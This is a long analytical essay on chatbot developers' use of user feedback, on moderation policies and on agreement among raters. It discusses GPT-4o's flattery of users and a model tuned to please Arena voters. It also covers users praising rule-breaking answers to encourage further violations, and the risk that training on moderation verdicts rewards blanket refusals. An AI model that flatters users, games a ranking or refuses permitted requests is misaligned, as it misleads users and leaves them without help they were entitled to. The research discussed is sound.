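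People who dislike flattery may also drop out of the data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. If many people do this, the clicks on personal conversations will come increasingly from people who enjoy flattery, and a developer could mistake the departure of those who dislike it for growing satisfaction.

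After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but hard to do. Han and colleagues warn that a long-term signal such as retention is much harder to predict from a single answer. Retention doesn't prove that users benefit either, since HH had done well on that measure. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments on conflicts between people, in which participants who received sycophantic answers were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again and less likely to say they should apologise. To find out whether the advice was good, a developer would have to ask the participants again some weeks later, and perhaps ask the other person in the conflict too.

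## What can users' corrections, reports and votes teach?

A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong with an answer, but a user who replies "that's the wrong Springfield" also identifies the mistake. People give this kind of detail when they correct a chatbot in their next message or report a fault to its developer. On public comparison sites, they make a simpler judgement by choosing the better of two answers.

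Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the detail in feedback helps. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each of a set of good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers. Qwen3-8B repaired 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. So a bare "that's wrong" gave about a third of the improvement that a full correction did. Gemini 3 Flash wrote this feedback when it planted the errors, so the feedback was based on exact information about them, which real users often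 lack.

### Corrections in the next message

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how real users correct chatbots, using two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. WildChat comes from people who let researchers log their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. The team read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out.

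Negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare. The second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of the 74 usable LMSYS conversations. These rates don't mean that most answers were bad. An earlier team had picked the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback, and a request to label a graph's axis counts as negative even if the user thought of it only after seeing the graph.

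Liu and colleagues then tested whether the complaints made better training data. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to prompts that had drawn a complaint, both with and without the complaint in its input. It also answered randomly chosen prompts for comparison. The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these answers at a time. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

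| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Answers written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. Training on LMSYS chats gave the same result on WildBench, but on MT-Bench the complaints helped only Vicuna. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's users state their requests clearly, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Errors in sorting the messages may also have contributed. On conversations labelled by hand, the team's automatic method found only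 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

### Did the graders miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way answers are graded. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked models to improve the original answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw them and 70% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two improved answers without seeing the complaint, it more often preferred the answer written without the complaint.

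The team then looked only at cases where the answer written with the complaint fixed the fault and the other answer didn't. The judge picked the fixed answer in just 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases weren't all preferences for the faulty answer.

A further test with planted errors suggests that models miss the same faults when judging answers as when writing them. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B in which only one answer had fixed the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix that error without help, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. This is the paper's best evidence that users can notice faults a model would miss.

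Both teams find that automatic graders often prefer answers written without the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback is a noisy signal, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the graders are wrong. Neither explanation accounts for all the results. GPT-4 graded both of Liu's tests, so a general bias against feedback would not explain the gains on MT-Bench. Grader mistakes might explain the losses on WildBench if they are more common on harder questions, which would fit the test with planted errors.

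Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no model, so they have not shown that Liu's models were better than their scores indicated. For real conversations, a "fix" meant that the new answer did what the complaint asked. An answer written with the complaint in view has an advantage on that measure, and it counts as a fix even if the user was mistaken. When the team checked these verdicts by hand, agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

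Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on real follow-up messages, and some of their tests don't need an AI grader. Their method has the model look at an answer again with the user's next message in view. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_i is the token, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_<i is the part of the answer before the token, and π is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user objects. If a word in that sentence had a probability of 40% before the objection and 5% after it, A_i is −2.1, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated next message should hardly change the probabilities, so the method doesn't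 need a separate step to find complaints. But if the model gives in to a user who is wrong, training will strengthen the mistake.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a software-graded test of instruction following, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on an AI-graded test, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding prompts. Most of the gains are small, but they are evidence that corrections are not too noisy to train on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from training on users' natural replies, again using a fixed set of conversations.

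### When polite thanks teach failure

A model that keeps learning from reactions to its own work faces an extra danger, because mistakes in one round of training affect what it does next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this in 127 simulated runs of small models. In most runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

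When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose and then fell. Kongsilp therefore trained a second small model to judge from the shopper's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded.

An early version of this second model scored politeness as approval. When the assistant failed to buy the loafers one simulated shopper wanted, the shopper still thanked it warmly for trying. The second model gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Three of five runs trained on such examples on the first night. In those runs, the assistant mostly stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 points and had not recovered when the runs ended two weeks later.

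A later version ignored any reaction that it didn't judge to be a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for signs of success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, although Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline.

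Even sincere, clear approval is unreliable if the user can't see the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but could not see the company's database. They often thanked the assistant for changes it had not made correctly, and 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, when conversations were judged by their true outcome, so mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.

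Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those that trained on a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly because a collapsed model produces more failures to train on. The first night is a better test because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below.

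We can't infer from these runs how often real customers' thanks would mislead a developer, because Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers and a much larger model might not collapse after a few bad examples. But real customers could easily make the same mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot to cancel a subscription will thank it when it says it has done so, and find out only at the end of the month that it hasn't.

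### What happens to a report

Users can also report faults outside the conversation, through a form or by flagging an answer. Developers publish little about how they handle these reports. Anthropic may train on the reports but does not describe how it selects them.

Before using a report, staff need to confirm that the fault exists and decide whether it concerns everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint reflects her preference and shouldn't change the recipes other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which complaints in real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It selected 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer accepted 86% of its decisions in a sample.

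Suppose a chatbot writes a packing list for a flight and puts the spare lithium batteries in the checked suitcase. A user reports that airlines forbid this, and staff confirm that she is right. They can save her prompt and use it to test whether each new version of the model puts the batteries in hand luggage. They can have someone write a correct list and use it as an example for the model to imitate, or pair it with the faulty list as a comparison. They can also update the labelling instructions so that raters check travel safety rules.

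A test only detects the fault, while a training example can correct it. After training the model on the example, staff need to test it with a differently worded prompt, because it may have learned only that one packing list. A rule affects far more answers, and a badly written one could fill every holiday plan with warnings.

Published cases include Meta's correction of characters that answered Hindi in English, and the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the complaints about GPT-4o.

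### Volunteers and public votes

Some people give feedback because they want to help build or compare models. In 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, a free public dataset of about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how they wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, then ranked one another's replies. The project showed that volunteers could produce demonstrations and rankings on a scale that had mostly required paid raters, though the models trained on the data are long obsolete. It also depended on who had the time and interest to join, and most of those who answered its survey were young men.

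LMArena, originally Chatbot Arena and now Arena, asks much less of users. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By August 2026, its main text ranking was based on more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency (2026). LMArena (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, and that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses.

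The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used for reward models. It reports the scores on the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the November 2026 ranking reported by ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the first model had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501. By this formula, voters would choose the first model over the tenth only about 54% of the time.

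Voters know what they asked for, but they may not check whether the answers are true, and may prefer long or flattering ones. In 2026 Arena added a separate measure that extracts claims from answers and checks them. The voters also aren't a cross-section of chatbot users. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes them as a community of model enthusiasts, and Arena's developers expected mainly enthusiasts and researchers to use it, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

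#### The dispute over private tests

In 2025, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. These companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

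LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It said that large companies test more models because they build more, and that it had tested nine models for Cohere in 2025. Both sides had something to gain, since Cohere's models compete on the ranking and LMArena began charging AI companies for evaluations later in 2025.

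The researchers and LMArena disagree most about how much a company gains by picking the best of many versions of a model. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the researchers found a gain of around 100 points from ten versions, even when these barely differ. With that gain, an average model would win 64% of its votes against an equal. LMArena says the figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would give a win rate just under 52%.

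A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. If ten versions are equally good, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. In the November 2026 ranking, a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of 10 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 5. Luck would then add about 8 points with ten versions and 11 with fifty. To gain 100 points, a company would need versions that actually differ in how much voters like them, and the best version would then keep its lead as new votes came in.

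But voters can prefer a version of a model that isn't better for other uses. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the site, and the ordinary version did much worse there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that training on the site's data improved a model's results by up to 112% on similar prompts. LMArena objects that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure what human voters would choose. This objection is a good reason to doubt the 112% figure, but it doesn't apply to the Llama 4 example.

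LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the winner's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but a model tuned to please these particular voters will keep its advantage.

### Who is missing, and who is hostile

Many users give no feedback that a developer can learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop around 6,000 because they ended after a single answer. Some users had probably got what they needed, and others had given up. If people are more likely to leave after a very bad answer than after a slightly flawed one, the worst failures will be underrepresented in the corrections.

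Privacy settings also change whose feedback a developer sees. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users are lawyers, and 10% of them allow training on their chats, compared with 60% of everyone else. Lawyers then make up less than 2% of the people in the training data. The developer could give their chats more weight if it knew who they were, but that wouldn't recover the confidential cases that none of them shared. WildChat has a similar gap, since people with secrets had good reason not to share their logs in exchange for free access.

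Collecting chats by default can reduce this gap, but it gives users less privacy. OpenAI's setting is on unless customers object, so the company also collects chats from people who have never thought about whether to share them. Feedback buttons distort the sample in another way. If someone uses Claude every day without allowing training on her chats, and presses the button only when Claude fails, Anthropic may receive her complaints without the hundreds of chats that went well.

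Hostile users matter because they may be more willing than others to give feedback. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise a model when it complied with an inappropriate request, and in the LMSYS chats they often did so to encourage it to break its rules further. A developer that rewarded all praised answers would train the model to comply with such requests. False feedback can also introduce errors into a model.

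Developers can't filter out dishonest feedback by discarding whatever is unusual, because an honest report of a rare fault is unusual too. A sudden wave of similar complaints may come from an organised campaign or from hundreds of people who ran into the same bug, and staff may have to try the prompts themselves to find out which.

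## Do social media moderation rules suit chatbot answers?

Social media moderation rules can help developers recognise text that a chatbot should almost never produce, but they're a poor guide to what it should say instead. The rules list banned or restricted kinds of content, with definitions and examples, and platforms use them to decide whether a user's post stays up. AI developers now use similar lists to label training data, screen requests and tell raters which answers are unacceptable.

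### From comment sections to chatbots

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores the "toxicity" of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used the service in their comment sections, and AI researchers soon adopted it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used the scores to filter training data for language models, and in 61 they used the scores to evaluate the models.

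In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. OpenAI also used it to compare InstructGPT's toxicity with GPT-3's. But Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, which doesn't fit a private chat very well. If a novelist asks a chatbot for a villain's speech, nobody else is in the conversation to leave it. Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

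OpenAI built its own detector, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Its five broad categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three more, for the worst cases, covered sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The policy listed some content as permitted, such as sex education and hate speech quoted for comment. By 2026, OpenAI's public moderation service had 13 categories, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

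#### What did OpenAI borrow?

In OpenAI's paper, Markov and colleagues say they trained the detector partly on half of the comments in a public Jigsaw training set and on academic collections of tweets. They mention YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems but don't say that they copied either company's rules. The overlap between OpenAI's categories and those of social media platforms doesn't show that OpenAI copied them, because anyone listing harmful kinds of text would probably include hate and violence.

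The borrowed data also caused errors. The detector gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. It could also classify the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, since 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. An early version classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

To correct this, the team added 69,000 artificial examples. Some applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a black blanket, to teach the detector that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough on its own to make a text hateful. The artificial examples raised the detector's score for recognising hate in OpenAI's traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic raised it to 0.843, so data from the product helped more than the artificial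 examples did.

### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

People have to read and label examples of abuse before a detector can recognise it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, describes how OpenAI outsourced some of this work to Sama, a San Francisco company with employees in Kenya. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some with graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. About three dozen workers labelled them in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

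OpenAI confirmed that this work contributed to a detector later built into ChatGPT and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data. Much of the text seemed to come from the internet, so the workers were not mainly judging a chatbot's answers. Their labels affected ChatGPT by determining what the detector and filters let through. When Perrigo writes that OpenAI was following Facebook and other social media companies, he means their method of training software on labelled examples of abuse, not their definitions of abuse.

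The workers' account of their conditions differs from Sama's.

| | Workers and documents seen by TIME | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Group and individual sessions, with therapists available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama said that this also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

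All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse and called the experience torture. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Markov and colleagues describe similar protections for the people who labelled data for OpenAI's detector, including vetting by counsellors beforehand. They don't name the vendors, so we can't tell whether Sama was one of them.

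The pace may have affected the labels too. At 250 passages a shift, a worker had about two minutes for each, but some passages were well over 1,000 words and would take at least four minutes to read. Sama put the number at 70 a shift, which would allow an average of nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were also hard to classify at any speed. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a rape victim later seemed to respond willingly. The document recording her question contains no reply.

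Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had started collecting violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI project, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions that referred to illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never meant to collect such images and had not opened them. Managers told four workers that the reason was TIME's recent exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects and the rest lost their jobs. One worker said they had told Sama that they relied on the work to provide for their families.

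### One request under two sets of rules

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I run a gardening forum. Write ten nasty comments about immigrants, like the ones people post under news stories, so I can test my comment filter."

A moderator would judge the ten comments as if someone had posted them. OpenAI's 2022 policy classified derogatory stereotypes about a group as hateful, so the moderator would have to remove the comments. The policy allowed hate speech quoted for commentary, but ten newly invented insults don't clearly qualify. The request contains no insult, so it could stay.

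A rater has to decide which answer the model should give, and there are at least three to consider.

| Possible answer | Moderator's decision | What the rater has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Writes all ten comments | Remove | They would test the filter, but the user could also post them |
| Says only "I can't help with that" | Keep | It can't spread abuse, but it leaves the user with nothing |
| Writes ten innocent comments that mention immigrants, and suggests a public test set for the hateful ones | Keep | It shows whether the filter blocks innocent comments, and helps the user find the rest |

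The last two answers get the same verdict under the moderator's rules, though one is much more useful. A model trained only on these verdicts could earn a perfect score by refusing every request. Judging how helpful each answer is as well would prevent that.

The rater also has to guess who is asking. The user may really run a forum, or he may want material to harass his neighbours. A moderator can often check a post's thread, author and target, and other people may already have read the post. Only the user can see a chatbot's answer at first, and its effect depends on what he does with it.

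OpenAI dropped InstructGPT's "potentially harmful" label because it required the same guesswork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also points out that toxic text could be useful for training a toxicity detector, a use much like the forum owner's.

With a narrower label, such as "denigrates a protected class", a rater can say yes to the ten comments without knowing anything about the user. But a moderator would judge them the same way. Raters can apply the label consistently because it ignores what the comments are for.

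### Meta's rules for its own chatbots

By 2025, Meta had separate rules for chatbots, which Reuters made public in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

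Under these standards, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although it couldn't describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It couldn't use hate speech, except for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. For example, it could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it said the story was untrue.

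Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. He said other passages Reuters had raised had not changed. Meta didn't comment on the examples about race and the royal family, and declined to share the new version. It later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's leaked chatbot rules align with the company's push* (2025).

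Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots produce some of this material. She sees a moral and technical difference between a platform letting a user post something troubling and the platform producing it, though the law is unsettled. A platform may tolerate a user's offensive argument because it doesn't want to police opinions, but that reason is much weaker when the company's own product writes the argument.

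Meta's standards resemble a moderation policy in that they sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, though Reuters doesn't report that Meta adapted them from its rules for Facebook posts. According to the document, acceptable outputs weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor could use the standards to reject an answer, but would need other instructions to choose the better of two acceptable ones.

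Some entries also offered alternatives to refusal. If a user asked for an image of a man disembowelling a woman, for example, the model could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her. For a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the suggested substitute was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Moderators don't need instructions like these, because they can delete a post without writing a better one. The chainsaw picture may still be a bad answer, because the policy limits how violent the image can be but doesn't address whether the user should get one at all.

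### Innocent words and polite threats

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether current software can distinguish hateful text from harmless text when the wording is misleading. They used HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. One kind of sentence looked hateful but was harmless, such as sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. The other kind expressed hatred of a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

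The researchers tested five systems, including two large guard models from 2025, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Guard models screen requests to chatbots or the chatbots' answers.

| Language | Harmless text flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless text flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 65.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
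| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard catches almost all the English hate, but it also flags most of the harmless sentences that resemble it. A developer could make it less strict, but it would then miss more hate. To compare systems regardless of strictness, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. PolyGuard reached 87% in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters. On a comparable measure, native speakers scored 99%, 86% and 92% respectively.

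If a developer blocked every request that such a model flagged, many of the errors in the first two columns would become false refusals. For example, a teacher might not get help with a lesson about racist propaganda. But the study measured flags, not refusals, and a developer can also check flagged requests more closely instead of blocking them. The guard models are meant to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so a test of hate speech doesn't show how well they do that. The paper's lead author and one co-author also work for a company that builds safety systems, which gives them an interest in finding fault with existing ones.

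Some harmful messages contain nothing that a list of banned words would catch. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from an older sister planning a surprise present but alarming from an adult stranger to a 13-year-old. Telling the two apart requires knowing who sent the message, who received it and what else was said. The researchers found no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody knows how well detectors handle them.

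Chatbots can also do harm in ways that a list of banned content was never meant to cover. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could do harm in friendly language, and a polite answer can give the wrong dose of a medicine. None of the five broad categories in OpenAI's 2022 policy covers false or flattering answers as such, so a detector could work as intended and still let them through.

Self-harm is difficult for a different reason, because a label that correctly identifies the subject doesn't show how a chatbot should reply. OpenAI's 2022 category included any graphic description of self-harm, which could cover a message from someone who describes how she has hurt herself and asks for help. A platform might hide her post to protect other readers, but a chatbot that refused to talk to her would fail the person most at risk.

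### Dialect and toxicity labels

Toxicity labels can also penalise the way someone speaks. In 2019, Sap and colleagues (cited by Sabadin and colleagues) found that models trained on widely used hate speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. So at least part of the bias came from annotators misreading unfamiliar speech, and a line about dialect in the labelling instructions may reduce it.

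This bias can affect a language model before anyone rates its answers. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective flagged African American English too often, so developers who filtered training data with it removed a disproportionate amount of that dialect. The resulting model would have been trained on less of it and would probably have interpreted it less accurately. Testing the model with Perspective wouldn't reveal this problem, because Perspective measures toxicity, not comprehension.

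Reward models have a similar problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how well reward models predict which of two texts people prefer when both are in African American Language and when both are matched versions in White Mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average for African American Language, and they often scored those texts below the mainstream versions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) links this to bias in data filters and harmful-content detectors, and argues that dialect bias runs through the whole training process.

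The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't prove that moderation data caused the reward models' bias. Reward models learn mainly from raters' choices between answers, and raters may prefer mainstream English for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Safety ratings can also vary with the rater's background. To find the cause, a developer would have to train otherwise identical reward models with and without the moderation labels, then test both on the two dialects.

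### What moderation teams do well

The best argument for moderation rules is that people can apply them consistently. When labelling instructions are vague, raters fall back on their own judgement, and Markov and colleagues found that the resulting inconsistency made their detector perform worse. Vague definitions may also help explain why Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers agreed so little in 2022.

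OpenAI held regular sessions where raters and auditors discussed cases they had disagreed on, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Splitting categories by severity also reduced disagreement. Raters may argue about whether an insult to a group and a threat to kill its members are equally hateful, but they can easily put the two in different subcategories.

Moderation teams also know how to check raters' work on rare problems. Only 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was hateful, so a rater who marked everything as safe would be right about hate 99.8% of the time. The auditors therefore chose 10 texts in each category that raters had marked as undesired, and 10 that the detector scored as having an above 50% chance of being undesired. They also looked for labels that contradicted the predictions of a model trained on other data. If more than 30% of a sample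 of these labels were wrong, raters labelled the whole group again.

This approach suits content that is unacceptable whoever asks for it, such as sexual material about children. Raters don't need to guess the user's purpose, and a firm rule protects against persuasive cover stories. For requests like the forum owner's, the rules can still reliably identify hateful text, and a rater can then decide what to do about it.

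Newer guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, let developers write their own policy in the prompt, so a children's tutoring service and a crime writer's assistant can have different rules. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt define harm, and that developers don't track changes to prompts any more carefully than changes to models. Untracked changes can greatly affect results. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a public record of the change, researchers rescored an old set of prompts and found that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%.

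Precise rules and trained staff also don't prevent bad labels if the rule is wrong. Meta's passage on conversations with children included concrete examples, and several departments had approved it. Contractors who followed it carefully would have agreed with one another, and training on their labels would have produced behaviour that Meta now says it should never have allowed.

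## What does training do when raters disagree?

When raters disagree about two answers, the usual reward model still gives each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning pushes the chat model towards the one with the higher score. The chat model can therefore end up almost always giving the kind of answer that only a slim majority of raters preferred. This does little harm if the minority made careless mistakes, but it matters more if they wanted something different.

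### How often do raters agree?

Researchers usually report an agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, so a rate of 50% tells us nothing. To correct for chance, we subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce and divide by the most that raters could have gained over it:

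corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

These raters agreed on 73% of two-way choices, where chance alone would produce 50% agreement. That puts them 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

The correction also lets us compare tasks with different numbers of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers chose the best of four texts and agreed about 60% of the time. Random choices among four texts would agree only 25% of the time, so the corrected figure is 0.47, almost the same as the one for 73% agreement.

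In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), raters and researchers compared pairs of summaries. The table also includes InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The last column gives the formula's result for each published rate.

| Year | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
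|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best of four texts | Researchers with one another | 60% | 0.47 |
| 2019 | Best of four texts | Researchers with raters | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| 2020 | Better of two summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020 | Better of two summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT's answers | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
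| 2022 | InstructGPT's answers | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| 2022 | Anthropic's chat answers | Crowd workers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

Stiennon's raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The margins of error (2 and 4 points) overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The team had also trained its raters to match the researchers' judgements, so the 77% partly measures how well that training worked.

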